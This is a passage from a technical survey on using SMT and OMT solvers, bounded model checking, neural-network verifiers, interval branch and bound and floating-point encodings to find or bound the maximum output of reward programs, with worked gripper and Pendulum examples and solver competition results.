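| unknown | The solver could neither find an input nor rule one out | Time ran out before the first witness |

The proposal also has a command to request another equally good solution. This would be useful for reward programs, because the first witness with the maximum reward may be harmless while another is harmful.

### A common framework

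The proposal builds on *Generalized Optimization Modulo Theories*, which describes all three procedures as versions of one search. The search keeps the best input found so far, a formula for the region that could still contain better inputs, and a list of branches that divide this region. One rule splits a branch into smaller ones. Another takes a solution from a branch, records it as the new best, and restricts the remaining region to better inputs. The third removes a branch that has no solutions.

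Never splitting gives the first procedure, and splitting the range of rewards in half gives bisection. OMT for linear arithmetic corresponds to searching a branch with an optimizer such as simplex instead of the ordinary solver. Tsiskaridze and colleagues prove that when the list is empty, the recorded input is optimal. If an optimum exists and no branch is unbounded, the version with an optimizer always reaches it after finitely many splits, even where the first procedure could run forever.

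The framework also allows combinations that existing tools don't support, such as optimizing strings and integers together. Objectives can have separate constraints, so finding the six path maxima of the gripper program becomes a single box problem. The 2024 paper contains proofs but no implementation or experiments, so it doesn't show which combination would be fastest.

### Optimizing C code with a model checker

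*Counterexample Guided Inductive Optimization* (2017) applies the first procedure directly to C code, so nobody has to write a formula by hand. It uses the bounded model checker ESBMC and minimizes a function, but reversing the comparisons turns it into a search for the highest reward. With the gripper program rewritten in C, the check looks like this:

```c
int D = nondet_int(), H = nondet_int();
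__ESBMC_assume(0 <= D && D <= 2 * p);
__ESBMC_assume(0 <= H && H <= p);
double r = reward((double) D / p, (double) H / p);
__ESBMC_assume(r > best);
assert(r <= best);
```

The last two lines contradict each other on purpose. The assumption keeps only inputs that beat the current candidate, `best`, and all of these violate the assertion. Any counterexample is therefore a better input. The search has two loops:

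1. Set p to 1, so that d and h are whole numbers, and set `best` to any starting value.
2. Run the model checker. If it returns a counterexample, compute its reward, store it in `best` and run the check again.
3. If the model checker reports success, no point on the current grid is better. Multiply p by 10, which adds a decimal place, and return to step 2.
4. Stop once the grid has the required number of decimal places.

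The coarse grids are quick to search and provide a good candidate for the finer ones. Declaring the inputs as arbitrary floating-point numbers instead would make the search space much larger.

The proof that this finds the global optimum covers only the points on the final grid. For the gripper with limited reach, the best rewards on grids with zero to three decimal places are 9, 10, 10.36 and 10.441, and the true limit is 10.45. The error shrinks here with each added decimal place, but for other programs it can be large and go unnoticed. If a program gave a bonus of 50 for distances between 0.0301 and 0.0304 metres, a grid with three decimal places would miss it.

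The method found the known minimum of all 30 test functions, each with two variables. The times, in seconds, varied enormously between the three solvers that ESBMC called:

| Function | Boolector | Z3 | MathSAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sphere | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cube | 170,779 (double) | 77,684 (double) | 5 |
| Price 4 | 16,049 (double) | 110,591 | 6 |
| Wayburn Seader 2 | 33,794 (double) | 36,324 | 37 |
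| Adjiman | 665 | 2,969 | 19,313 |
| Schaffer 4 | 6,785 | 14,738 | 33,897 |

MathSAT was the fastest solver on 18 of the 30 functions in the table, Boolector on eight and Z3 on three, with a tie between Boolector and Z3 on the remaining one. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes Boolector as routinely faster than the other two. MathSAT worked with floating-point numbers, while Boolector and Z3 used fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Where the fixed-point numbers overflowed or underflowed, the experiment switched to double precision, marked "double" above, which took longer. The table therefore compares combinations of solver and format. It seems sensible to try more than one combination on a new reward program.

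A simplified variant uses a known limit on the result. If a function can't be negative, the search can stop as soon as it finds a value within 0.00001 of zero. On the Cube function, the variant cut Boolector's time from 170,779 seconds, almost two days, to less than one second. It also checks several thresholds at once, but much of the speedup probably comes from skipping the final refutation, since the known limit proves that no lower value exists. A reward program with a proved upper bound could benefit in the same way.

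The fast variant is for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate local minima. After each grid, it searches only within one grid step of the previous optimum. It was up to thousands of times faster, but the proof that this is safe works for one variable and fails for two. For example, the convex function 10,000(y − 0.3x)² + (x − 4)² has its minimum of 0 at x = 4 and y = 1.2. The best whole-number point is x = y = 0, with a value of 16, because every whole-number point off the line y = 0.3x has a value of at least 100. Searching within one step of (0, 0) misses the minimum.

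*Counterexample Guided Inductive Optimization* also ran five conventional optimizers 20 times on each function. They were usually faster but less reliable. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines its best candidates, found the minimum in every run on 17 of the 30 functions. Some of the reported failures look doubtful. All five optimizers scored 0% on Step 2, whose minimum is a flat square around the origin and should be easy to find.

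Albuquerque and colleagues turned the method into a tool, OptCE, that takes a formula and a range for each variable and generates the C code. It can use CBMC as well as ESBMC, and it stops at three decimal places by default. For functions such as sine and cosine, it uses its own simplified C library, so it reports the optimum of that library's version of the function.

### Rewards from a neural network

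If part of the reward comes from a neural network, proving a limit on the network's output can give a tighter bound than treating the output as an arbitrary value. In the earlier example with the term 4p, proving that p never exceeds 0.3 when the gripper is a metre away would lower the term's limit there from 4 to 1.2.

Strong and colleagues compared two ways to find such limits with Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks. Their networks use the common ReLU units, which replace negative weighted sums with zero. Marabou normally answers yes-or-no questions, so the obvious approach is bisection, though each query searches much of the same network again.

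Their extension, MarabouOpt, searches once and keeps the best output found so far. For units whose sign it hasn't decided, it replaces the exact rule with two inequalities: the unit's output is at least zero and at least the weighted sum. This allows outputs that the real unit can't produce, so maximizing under these inequalities gives an upper bound for the real network. MarabouOpt then does one of three things:

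- If the bound is no higher than the best output found, it drops the branch.
- If the solution also obeys the exact rule for every unit, it is the true maximum of this branch.
- Otherwise, MarabouOpt picks an undecided unit and splits the branch into two, one where the weighted sum is positive and one where it is negative.

In the paper's small example, one branch reaches an output of 9. Another has an upper bound of 7, so MarabouOpt drops it without splitting it further. A search over program paths can drop paths that can't beat the best reward found so far in the same way, except that it branches on each `if` instead of each unit.

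MarabouOpt ran faster than bisection. It outperformed MIPVerify, which gives the whole network to a mixed-integer optimizer, in some cases and did worse in others.

The same search can find the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen output. For a reward program, this could show how little an image of an empty gripper has to change before the network classifies it as a grasp.

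## Products, roots and exponentials over the real numbers

The simplex method, on which νZ and OptiMathSAT rely, maximizes only linear formulas, such as those of the gripper program. Many reward programs also square errors, compute distances, multiply one score by another or take exponentials. How hard such a term is for a solver depends on what it translates to:

| In the code | In the formula | Arithmetic |
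| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error, `(h - 0.5)**2` | The same square | Polynomial |
| Distance, `sqrt(x*x + y*y)` | A new variable s with s ≥ 0 and s² = x² + y² | Polynomial |
| Ratio, `a / b` | A new variable q with q·b = a and b ≠ 0 | Polynomial |
| Product of two scores, `near * lifted` | The same product, or an if-then-else term if one factor is always 0 or 1 | Polynomial, or linear |
| Angle stored as cosine x and sine y | x² + y² = 1 | Polynomial |
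| Exponential of a distance, `exp(-5*d)` | The same exponential | Transcendental |
| Sine or cosine of an angle, `cos(theta)` | The same cosine | Transcendental |

Polynomials need only addition and multiplication. Transcendental functions satisfy no polynomial equation, so an extra variable with polynomial constraints can't replace them the way it can replace a square root. The row for ratios includes the condition b ≠ 0 because SMT-LIB lets a/0 be any number. Without it, a solver could return a witness with b = 0 and a reward of a million, even though Python would stop with an error on that input.

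Gymnasium's Pendulum environment mixes several kinds of arithmetic. It clips the torque, which takes two branches and no products. It squares the angle, speed and torque, which makes the reward a polynomial. Before squaring the angle, it subtracts a whole number of turns, which introduces an integer. Using the normalized angle as the input removes the integer and leaves only polynomials.

### Bounding the Pendulum term by term

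With θ for the normalized angle, ω for the speed and u for the torque, the Pendulum reward is

r = −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²)

If x lies between −a and a, then a² − x² = (a − x)(a + x) is a product of two nonnegative numbers, so x² ≤ a². This gives θ² ≤ π², ω² ≤ 64 and u² ≤ 4, which together imply the documented lower limit of −16.2736044. A solver given these three inequalities as cuts can finish the proof with linear arithmetic.

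π has infinitely many decimals, so the formula needs a slightly larger number as the limit for θ. Rounding up to 3.1415927 is too coarse, because the wider range lets the reward fall to −16.2736047 and makes the query r < −16.2736045 satisfiable. With 3.14159266, the query is unsatisfiable, and this result also holds for the true range, which is narrower.

Now suppose the programmer wants to encourage movement towards upright. The product θω is negative during such movement, so the programmer adds it to the penalty with a coefficient c:

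r = −(θ² + cθω + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²)

For c = 0.5, bounding each term still gives the exact lower limit, about −28.84, because θ = −π, ω = −8 and u = 2 make every term as large as possible. The upper limit it gives, 12.57, is too high. It combines the largest value of −0.5θω with squares of 0, but the squares are all 0 only when the pendulum is still and upright, where the product is also 0. The true maximum is 0, because the first three terms in the brackets equal (θ + 0.25ω)² + 0.0375ω², which is never negative.

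For c = 0.7, the same terms equal (θ + 0.35ω)² − 0.0225ω², which can be negative. The maximum is 1.44, at θ = −2.8, ω = 8 and no torque. In this state the pendulum hangs almost straight down and swings at top speed, yet it scores more on that step than one standing upright. Over a full turn at constant speed, the gains and losses from the product cancel, so this one-step gain does not by itself give a strategy for a whole episode. Bounding each term separately gives 12.57 for the first coefficient and 17.59 for the second, but these bounds don't show that only the second coefficient changes the best state.

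### Which questions have an algorithm

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1940s that an algorithm can decide every formula built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, even with quantifiers. A computer can therefore always answer the question about c, given enough time and memory.

No such algorithm exists for the integers, because no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970. Rewriting a reward program in whole millimetres helps tools that lack floating-point support, but it can make the program's products harder to analyze. If the inputs have stated ranges, there are finitely many of them, so a solver can still decide the question by search, though the number may be very large.

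With the sine function, formulas over the real numbers can define the integers. If p lies between 3 and 4 and sin p = 0, then p must be π, so sin(px) = 0 holds exactly when x is an integer. Any question about integer equations can therefore be written as a formula over the real numbers with sine, and since no algorithm can decide all such questions, none can decide all such formulas. This construction requires an unlimited range for x. If the argument of the sine stays between −π and π, the sine is zero at only three values. For formulas with exponentials but no sine, Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that a decision algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true.

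Reward programs usually have bounded inputs, so the practical limit is running time. According to *Optimization Modulo Non-Linear Arithmetic via Incremental Linearization*, by Bigarella, Cimatti and colleagues, most solvers that can decide every polynomial formula over the reals rely on cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

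Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins introduced in the 1970s, divides the space of inputs into finitely many cells. Within a cell, no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so testing one point per cell decides the whole formula. Take the query r > 0 for the Pendulum with c = 0.5. Torque can only lower the reward, so u can be 0, and the query becomes

θ² + 0.5θω + 0.1ω² < 0

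1. **Eliminate θ.** For a fixed ω, the left side is a quadratic in θ. Its discriminant, which determines how many roots it has, is 0.25ω² − 0.4ω² = −0.15ω². The number of roots can change only where the discriminant is 0, at ω = 0.
2. **Divide the remaining line.** This gives three parts, ω < 0, ω = 0 and ω > 0, with −1, 0 and 1 as test values.
3. **Bring θ back.** For ω = −1 and ω = 1, the quadratic has no roots, so there is one cell each. For ω = 0, it has the root θ = 0, which gives three cells.
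4. **Test one point per cell.** The left side is negative at none of the five points, so the query is unsatisfiable.

With c = 0.7, the discriminant is 0.09ω², and the quadratic has two roots whenever ω ≠ 0. For ω = 1, the roots are −0.5 and −0.2. The cell between them contains θ = −0.3, where the left side is −0.02. The reward there is therefore 0.02, and the query is satisfiable.

The elimination step makes the method slow. Each time it eliminates a variable, it produces one new polynomial for each existing polynomial, to mark where that polynomial's roots merge, and one for each pair, to mark where their roots cross. Ten polynomials can therefore produce 55 after one variable is eliminated, 1,540 after two and 1,186,570 after three, and their degrees grow as well. Removing one variable from a reward formula can reduce solving time more than removing a dozen branches.

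Two newer methods compute only the cells they need. One is model-constructing search, which Jovanović and de Moura published in 2012. Monniaux recommends it for diamond formulas because it chooses numbers during the search. On the query with c = 0.5, it might try ω = 1 first and find that no θ works. The discriminant shows that no θ works for any ω > 0, so the solver records ω ≤ 0 as a new constraint. Trying ω = −1 rules out all negative speeds in the same way, and ω = 0 fails because θ² can't be negative. A solver limited to the comparisons in the original formula could not have recorded these constraints, because none of those comparisons was about ω alone.

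Cylindrical algebraic coverings, from a 2021 paper by Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues, work with the usual pairing of a SAT solver and a theory solver. The SAT solver picks the branch outcomes, and the theory solver tries values of ω. When a value fails, the theory solver finds an interval containing it where the same failure occurs. If the intervals cover the whole line, as ω > 0, ω < 0 and ω = 0 do here, that combination of branch outcomes is impossible and the SAT solver tries another.

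All three methods are exact for polynomials over the reals, and each returns "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" if given enough time. The witness can be irrational. For example, if the best state has x = √½, the solver stores x as the root of 2x² − 1 that lies between two fractions, and running the program on that state requires rounding x.

### Replacing curves with straight lines

Incremental linearization, which does not use cells, replaces every product with a new variable, sends the resulting linear formula to an ordinary solver, and adds facts about multiplication only when the solver's answer violates them.

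Suppose a program rewards a robot's speed x, between 0 and 1, and subtracts x² for the energy used. The query is whether x − x² can exceed 0.3. With q in place of x² and the obvious fact q ≥ 0, the search could run like this:

1. The linear solver returns x = 1 and q = 0, for a reward of 1. This witness is spurious, because 1² isn't 0.
2. The parabola x² lies on or above each of its tangents. At the point a, the tangent is 2ax − a², since x² − 2ax + a² = (x − a)² ≥ 0. For a = 1, this gives the constraint q ≥ 2x − 1, which excludes the witness.
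3. The linear solver returns x = 0.5 and q = 0, for a reward of 0.5. This is spurious too, since 0.5² is 0.25.
4. The tangent at 0.5 gives q ≥ x − 0.25. Now x − q is at most 0.25, so the query is unsatisfiable.

Every solution of the original formula satisfies the added constraints, so if the linear formula is unsatisfiable, the original is too. For a product of two different variables, the constraints are planes. If x > a and y < b, then (x − a)(y − b) is negative, so xy < bx + ay − ab. Setting both variables to θ, with a = −p and b = p, gives θ² < p², which is the inequality from the Pendulum proof.

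When the linear formula is satisfiable, its solution may still give products the wrong values. For each product xy, the solver therefore fixes x or y at its current value, which makes the product linear, and searches again under the same branch outcomes. Any solution it then finds satisfies the original formula exactly.

The loop may never end. If the query were instead whether x − x² can exceed 0.25, only the tangent at exactly 0.5 would prove that it cannot. A solver that added tangents at 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on would keep finding spurious witnesses.

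### Maximizing with products

Optimization over products has attracted little research. Tsiskaridze and colleagues, who sort published OMT techniques by theory, cite a single work for nonlinear arithmetic. Bigarella and colleagues extended incremental linearization to OMT and built it into OptiMathSAT. Turned around for maximization, each round has four steps:

1. Find an input that satisfies the original formula, using the loop above, and store its reward.
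2. Keep its branch outcomes, and let a linear optimizer maximize the reward with the products still replaced by variables. No input with these branch outcomes can exceed the result.
3. Fix one factor of each product near this optimum and maximize again. If this gives a better true input, store that instead.
4. Require a higher reward than the stored one, add the tangents that exclude spurious answers, and repeat.

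When no input satisfies the constraints any more, the stored input is the best. On x − x², the upper limits from the second step can fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 while the best true reward rises from 0 to 0.25. Once the relative gap between the upper limit and the best true reward is within a chosen tolerance, one part in a million by default, the solver moves on to other branch outcomes.

Bigarella and colleagues list three ways the procedure can run forever: it may keep finding spurious witnesses, its improvements may become ever smaller, or the optimum may be irrational. For a reward of x + y with x² + y² = 1, it could return 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on, but it can't return the maximum, √2, because it works only with fractions. If time runs out, it reports the best input found so far.

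Bigarella and colleagues tested OptiMathSAT and Z3 on 752 planning problems over the real numbers, with 300 seconds for each. OptiMathSAT reported an optimum for 17 problems and Z3 for 13. Separate solver runs confirmed 16 of OptiMathSAT's answers and seven of Z3's. Z3's other six answers were limits that the cost approaches without reaching, and the checks on them were inconclusive. Most of the remaining problems timed out, though some had no solution. When neither solver finished, Z3 had usually found the better solution, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this.

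OptiMathSAT and Z3 both did much better on 5,744 integer problems, where OptiMathSAT had 3,262 confirmed optima and Z3 had 1,957. The objective in each of these problems was a randomly chosen variable. The planning problems described sequences of up to 100 actions. A reward program that scores one step is likely to be far smaller, so the 17 solved cases are weak evidence of how well the solvers would handle it.

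None of the reported optima turned out to be wrong, but this required a special setting in Z3. With the default arithmetic solver, the tested version (4.8.10) produced a significant number of incorrect results, and Z3 didn't officially support nonlinear optimization. For a polynomial reward with few variables, bisection with ordinary queries is safer because each query can go to a solver that is complete for polynomials.

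### Results from the solver competition

SMT-COMP, the yearly competition for SMT solvers, has a separate category for nonlinear real arithmetic. In one track, solvers have to print a witness, which the organizers check. SMT-COMP (2025) gave 2,777 problems to four solvers on this track, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem:

| Solver | Solved | Solved within 24 seconds | Error score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
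| Yices2 | 2,105 | 2,075 | 435 |
| SMT-RAT | 2,090 | 2,024 | 0 |
| cvc5 | 2,017 | 2,000 | 0 |
| SMTInterpol | 13 | 7 | 0 |

SMT-RAT won because the ranking considers errors before the number of problems solved. The top three solvers each solved at most 66 more problems when the time limit rose from 24 seconds to 20 minutes, so a polynomial query that has run for half a minute is unlikely to finish soon.

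This track doesn't measure how well solvers prove problems unsatisfiable, which a proof of the maximum requires. For the previous year's main track, SMT-COMP's *QF_NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024) lists Z3-alpha, a version of Z3, in first place with 2,813 of 3,104 problems solved. cvc5 solved 2,788 and Yices2 solved 2,693. But cvc5 proved more problems unsatisfiable than Z3-alpha did, 1,428 against 1,395.

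Replacing a simulator call with an unknown function puts the problem in a related category that allows such functions alongside products. In SMT-COMP's *QF_UFNRA (Single Query Track)* (2025), Yices2 solved 47 of 48 problems and cvc5 solved 37. Unsatisfiable problems account for eight of the ten-problem difference, with Yices2 solving 16 of them and cvc5 eight. The ranking thus depends on the category, and it could easily change because this one has only a few dozen problems.

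### Exponentials and delta-satisfiability

Suppose a program multiplies the height of the cube by a factor that shrinks with the gripper's distance:

r = 10h · exp(−5d)

The ranges are 0 ≤ h ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ d ≤ 2, and the gripper's limited reach requires d ≥ h − 0.8. The maximum reward is 8, at d = 0 and h = 0.8. Lifting the cube higher forces d to increase, and the reward lost from the greater distance exceeds the reward gained from the extra height.

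dReal, a solver for such formulas, works with ranges instead of single numbers. To test whether r can reach 8.1, it can let each constraint narrow the ranges in turn. Since the exponential is at most 1, h must be at least 0.81. The reach limit then requires d ≥ 0.01, which lowers the exponential to at most 0.952 and raises the minimum for h to about 0.85. Now d must be at least 0.05, the exponential is at most about 0.78, and h would have to exceed 1. No height is left, so the query is unsatisfiable. If narrowing stalls, the solver splits a range in two and continues with each half.

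Ranges can shrink towards a point without ever showing that the point is an exact solution, so dReal accepts a tolerance δ and gives one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution. "Delta-satisfiable" means that the formula has a solution once its constraints are loosened by δ, for example from d ≥ h − 0.8 to d ≥ h − 0.8 − δ. Bigarella and colleagues stress that the original formula may still have no solution in this case. Allowing this weaker answer makes an algorithm possible even for formulas with sines and exponentials, provided all variables have bounded ranges.

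With δ = 0.001, dReal must return "unsatisfiable" for r ≥ 8.1, because even the loosened formula has no solution. The query r ≥ 8.005 has no solution either, but dReal may return "delta-satisfiable" because the loosened reach limit allows d = 0 and h = 0.801, where r is 8.01. To prove a bound, one should therefore leave a margin above the suspected maximum and choose δ well below that margin.

A small δ can change an input considerably. Loosening d² ≤ 0 to d² ≤ 0.001 lets the gripper be three centimetres from the cube instead of exactly at it. A large δ can make impossible paths look possible. In the original gripper program, the conditions h > 0.2 and h < 0.02 exclude each other, but with δ = 0.1 they become h > 0.1 and h < 0.12. A height of 0.11 satisfies both, so a solver could count the lifting term and the resting bonus together, although the original program gives neither at that height.

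dReal can optimize real-valued objectives as well. It doesn't handle the integer problems that Bigarella and colleagues used, nor their planning problems.

### Interval branch and bound

Engineers usually maximize functions with products and exponentials using mixed-integer nonlinear optimizers, which repeatedly solve simpler versions of the problem. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Process Systems Engineering* (Mistry, Callia D'Iddio and colleagues, 2018) rates these optimizers as stronger than SMT solvers on nonlinear functions and objectives but weaker on logical conditions. They typically handle about a hundred variables or constraints, and rounding errors can affect their answers.

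Interval branch and bound finds the maximum with a guarantee that holds despite rounding error. It computes with intervals, rounding lower ends down and upper ends up. For example, [1, 2] + [3, 5] is [4, 7]. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. Evaluating a reward this way on a box, which gives each input a range, produces an interval that contains the reward of every point in the box.

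The interval may be much wider than the function's true range. *GPU-based complete search for nonlinear minimization subject to bounds* (Zhang, Shan and Cagan, 2025) shows why with the function x − x². For x between 0 and 1, its values lie between 0 and 0.25, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1]·[0, 1] = [−1, 1] because it treats each occurrence of x as a separate variable. Rewriting the function as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)², where x occurs once, gives the exact range. Alternatively, dividing the range of x into 1,000 equal parts, applying interval arithmetic to each and combining the results gives [−0.001, 0.251].

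In the original Pendulum reward, each variable occurs only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range, provided the tool squares θ as one operation. If the code has `theta * theta`, the tool computes [−π, π]·[−π, π], which includes values as low as −9.87, although a square can't be negative. With the coupling term and c = 0.5, θ and ω each occur twice. The term −0.5θω then keeps the computed upper bound on r slightly above 0, however small the box around the upright position gets. The method can prove that r never exceeds 0.0001, but it can prove that r never exceeds 0 only if someone first rewrites the reward as a sum of squares.

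The search by Zhang and colleagues minimizes a function, so maximizing a reward means minimizing its negative. In terms of the reward, it keeps a list of boxes, starting with one that contains all inputs, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the box with the highest upper limit.
2. Evaluate the reward at sample points in the box, and update the best reward found so far.
3. Remove every box on the list whose upper limit is below this reward.
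4. Split the chosen box into many smaller ones and remove those that can't contain the maximum, again by their upper limits. If the reward has derivatives, also remove boxes where it only rises or only falls in some variable, except boxes on the edge of the allowed range.
5. Put the rest on the list.

The maximum always lies between the best reward found and the highest upper limit on the list, and the boxes on the list contain every input that attains it. Discarding boxes whose limit is too low is like discarding program paths that can't reach the maximum. A graphics processor suits the method because it can evaluate all the smaller boxes at the same time. Zhang and colleagues divide ten variables into four parts each, then divide the next ten in the following round. Dividing ten variables gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 boxes, whereas dividing 1,000 at once would give 4¹⁰⁰⁰.

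Zhang and colleagues ran the search on ten standard test functions, all with many local minima, until every remaining box was less than 0.0001 wide. With 1,000 variables, each function took between 20 minutes and an hour on a cloud server with one GPU. They tried more variables only on the Levy function, which took 104.61 hours with 10,000. They found no earlier guaranteed result for these functions with more than 80 variables.

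These functions seem unusually easy for the method, because the search took the smallest possible number of rounds on all of them. For example, each variable of the Levy function has a range of width 20, and reducing this below 0.0001 takes nine divisions by four. Each round divides ten of the 1,000 variables, so dividing every variable nine times takes 900 rounds. The search took exactly 900 and never had to go back and split a box that turned out not to contain the minimum. Five of the ten functions are sums in which each term contains one variable, like the original Pendulum reward, so one could minimize each term separately. A reward with strongly coupled variables, or with many states that score almost the same, could leave millions of boxes on the list after each round.

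The function need not be continuous, so in principle it can contain `if` statements. If a box spans a threshold, the evaluation has to combine the intervals from both branches. Constraints between inputs are harder to handle, because the method accepts only a separate range for each variable, and Zhang and colleagues leave other constraints to future work. Some constraints can be built into the function by substitution. For the gripper's reach, one can replace d with max(0, h − 0.8) + e and search over h from 0 to 1 and e from 0 to 2. This covers every allowed state, plus a few with d above 2. Replacing x and y with cos θ and sin θ makes the equation x² + y² = 1 hold automatically, and interval arithmetic can handle the two transcendental functions this introduces.

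## Floating-point arithmetic

No real number x satisfies both x > 0 and x + 10,000 ≤ 10,000, but almost a billion numbers do in single precision, the 32-bit format that GPU simulators usually use. Single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers between 8,192 and 16,384 are 1/1,024 apart, and the processor rounds every sum to the nearest of them. If x is at most half that gap, about 0.00049, then x + 10,000 rounds back to 10,000. Python's built-in floating-point numbers use double precision, which keeps 53 digits and lowers the limit to about 9 × 10⁻¹³. Almost half of all positive double-precision numbers are still below that limit, because floating-point numbers are closer together near zero.

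A proof or a witness over the reals can therefore fail for the code that runs. Bagnara, Carlier and colleagues (2013), in *Exploiting Binary Floating-Point Representations for Constraint Propagation*, give a single-precision example of each. The conditions x > 0 and x + 10¹² = 10¹² have no real solution, but every positive single-precision number up to almost 32,768 satisfies them. The conditions x < 10,000 and x + 10¹² > 10¹² hold for every real number between 0 and 10,000, but for no single-precision number. If these were path conditions, a solver for real arithmetic would rule out the first path and report the second as feasible, although the program can never take it.

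### Thresholds that rounding moves

Suppose a reward program gives one point for each step on which a robot stays within its energy budget:

```python
if used + effort <= 10000:
    r = r + 1
```

Over the reals, a solver can prove that once `used` is 10,000, the robot loses its point for any further effort. In single precision, an effort of 0.0004 still earns the point because the sum rounds to 10,000. If the program then stores the rounded sum in `used`, the total stays at 10,000, and the robot can collect points indefinitely as long as each effort is small enough.

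The gripper program has a similar problem if it computes d from two positions. If the gripper is at 0.15 metres and the cube at 0.1 metres along the table, with the cube one metre up, the distance in exact arithmetic is 0.05, so d < 0.05 is false and the reward is 9.95. But Python computes 0.15 − 0.1 as 0.04999999999999999, so the program adds the grasping bonus and returns 11.95. With the gripper at 0.55 and the cube at 0.5, also five centimetres apart, the computed distance is slightly above 0.05 and the program adds no bonus.

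Rounding can push a reward above its proven bound even without a branch. If a program has two bonuses of 0.1 and 0.2, a solver using real arithmetic proves that their sum never exceeds 0.3, but Python evaluates 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. The excess is harmless unless another line tests whether the reward is greater than 0.3.

The real numbers include neither infinity nor NaN. In *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless*, Gilot, Bergström and Darulova (2026) added floating-point support to Stainless, a verifier for Scala programs, and ran it on code from GitHub. One function, from the data-processing library Apache Spark, computes `2.0 * label * prediction`. For a very large label, the first product overflows to infinity, and multiplying infinity by a prediction of 0 gives NaN. Computing `label * prediction` first avoids this. In a reward program, one such NaN can spread through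 the training update to all of a neural network's weights.

Clipping does not remove NaN. The program with 12 joints tests whether c is below −1 and then whether it is above 1. Both comparisons are false if c is NaN, so c passes through unchanged. Of the 103 functions that Gilot and colleagues examined, nine compared floating-point numbers, and none of these handled NaN properly.

### Bit-blasting

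The solver has to model the processor's arithmetic for its answers to apply to the code itself. SMT-LIB has a theory of floating-point arithmetic that largely follows the IEEE 754 standard. A number consists of a sign bit, an exponent and a significand, and its value is ± significand × 2^exponent. In double precision, the exponent takes 11 bits and the significand 52, plus a leading 1 that the format doesn't store. The standard requires every basic operation to return the exact result, rounded by one of five rules. The usual rule rounds to the nearest number and, in a tie, to the one whose last bit is 0. Since the exact result and the rounding rule determine every bit of the output, a formula can reproduce it exactly.

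Most solvers do so by bit-blasting, which translates the arithmetic into Boolean formulas over individual bits and leaves the rest to a SAT solver. Gadelha and colleagues describe the four stages that ESBMC uses. For 0.0001 + 10,000 in single precision they work like this:

1. **Unpack.** Split each number into sign, exponent and significand. Here 10,000 is about 1.22 × 2¹³ and 0.0001 is about 1.64 × 2⁻¹⁴.
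2. **Operate.** Shift the smaller significand right by 27 places so that the exponents match, then add. The formula carries only three extra bits, so the digits of 0.0001 drop off the end, and the last extra bit merely records that something nonzero was there.
3. **Round.** The extra bits amount to less than half a unit in the last place, so the sum rounds down.
4. **Pack.** Put the three parts together again, which gives 10,000.

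An addition takes several hundred one-bit operations, most of them for shifts whose lengths depend on the inputs. A multiplication takes far more, because each of the 53 bits of one significand is multiplied by each of the 53 bits of the other, and the resulting 2,809 one-bit products must then be added. A simple encoding of one multiplication has nearly 50,000 clauses. Division works like long division on paper, with one subtraction of more than 50 bits for every bit of the quotient, and each subtraction depends on the outcome of the one before.

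A product of two inputs needs the full multiplication circuit, but the term 10h in the gripper program needs only a small part of it, because the significand of 10 has only two 1 bits and the product is therefore the sum of two shifted copies of h. *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization* (2026) states that the circuits also grow faster than linearly as operations are nested more deeply.

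The SMT-LIB theory of floating-point arithmetic has a square root but no exponential or sine. Gilot and colleagues replace each missing function with an arbitrary value that obeys a few proved properties, for example that a sine lies between −1 and 1. These properties were too weak for eight of the 19 benchmarks with such functions, and Stainless reported spurious counterexamples for those eight. The theory's remainder operation also differs from `%` in Scala and Python. In both languages, `14.5 % 1.5` is 1.0, because `%` subtracts the largest multiple of 1.5 below 14.5. The SMT-LIB remainder is −0.5, because it subtracts the nearest multiple. If a program normalizes angles, a translation that confuses the two operations can be off by a full turn.

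### How well the solvers do

ESBMC originally encoded floating-point numbers as fixed-point numbers, as in some of the optimization timings above, and in that encoding 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3. It later gained exact support through Z3 and MathSAT, which have the floating-point theory built in. Gadelha and colleagues then wrote a bit-blasting layer that works with any solver for bit-vectors. They tested it on 466 C programs from a verification competition, with 15 minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory for each:

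| Solver | Who translates the floating-point arithmetic | Programs verified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boolector | ESBMC | 421 |
| MathSAT | MathSAT | 414 |
| Z3 | Z3 | 390 |
| Z3 | ESBMC | 387 |
| MathSAT | ESBMC | 329 |

ESBMC gave no wrong answers with any of them. The best result came from a solver without built-in floating-point support, so a fast underlying SAT solver seems to matter more than a built-in theory. MathSAT is the exception. It solved 85 more programs with its own method, and these programs contain chains of multiplications. Gadelha and colleagues suspect that MathSAT benefits from reasoning about intervals of floating-point numbers, while bit-blasting discards the information that a group of gates computes a product. They could not confirm this because MathSAT is closed source.

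Bitwuzla, the successor to Boolector, now leads in most comparisons. SMT-COMP (2025) lists it first on 275 problems that use only floating-point arithmetic, with 255 solved within 20 minutes each. COLIBRI, which works by narrowing intervals, solved 232 and cvc5 solved 230. Of the unsatisfiable problems, Bitwuzla solved 115, COLIBRI 97 and cvc5 91. With a limit of 24 seconds per problem, COLIBRI solved 220 of the 275 and Bitwuzla 197.

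Adding bit-vectors, which a translation from C needs for its integers, does not make the competition problems harder. Bitwuzla and cvc5 both solved all 527 problems in that category of SMT-COMP (2025), Bitwuzla in 558 seconds of processor time and cvc5 in 3,214. When the problems also included arrays, Bitwuzla solved 624 of 627 and cvc5 solved 617 (SMT-COMP, *QF_ABVFP (Single Query Track)*, 2025).

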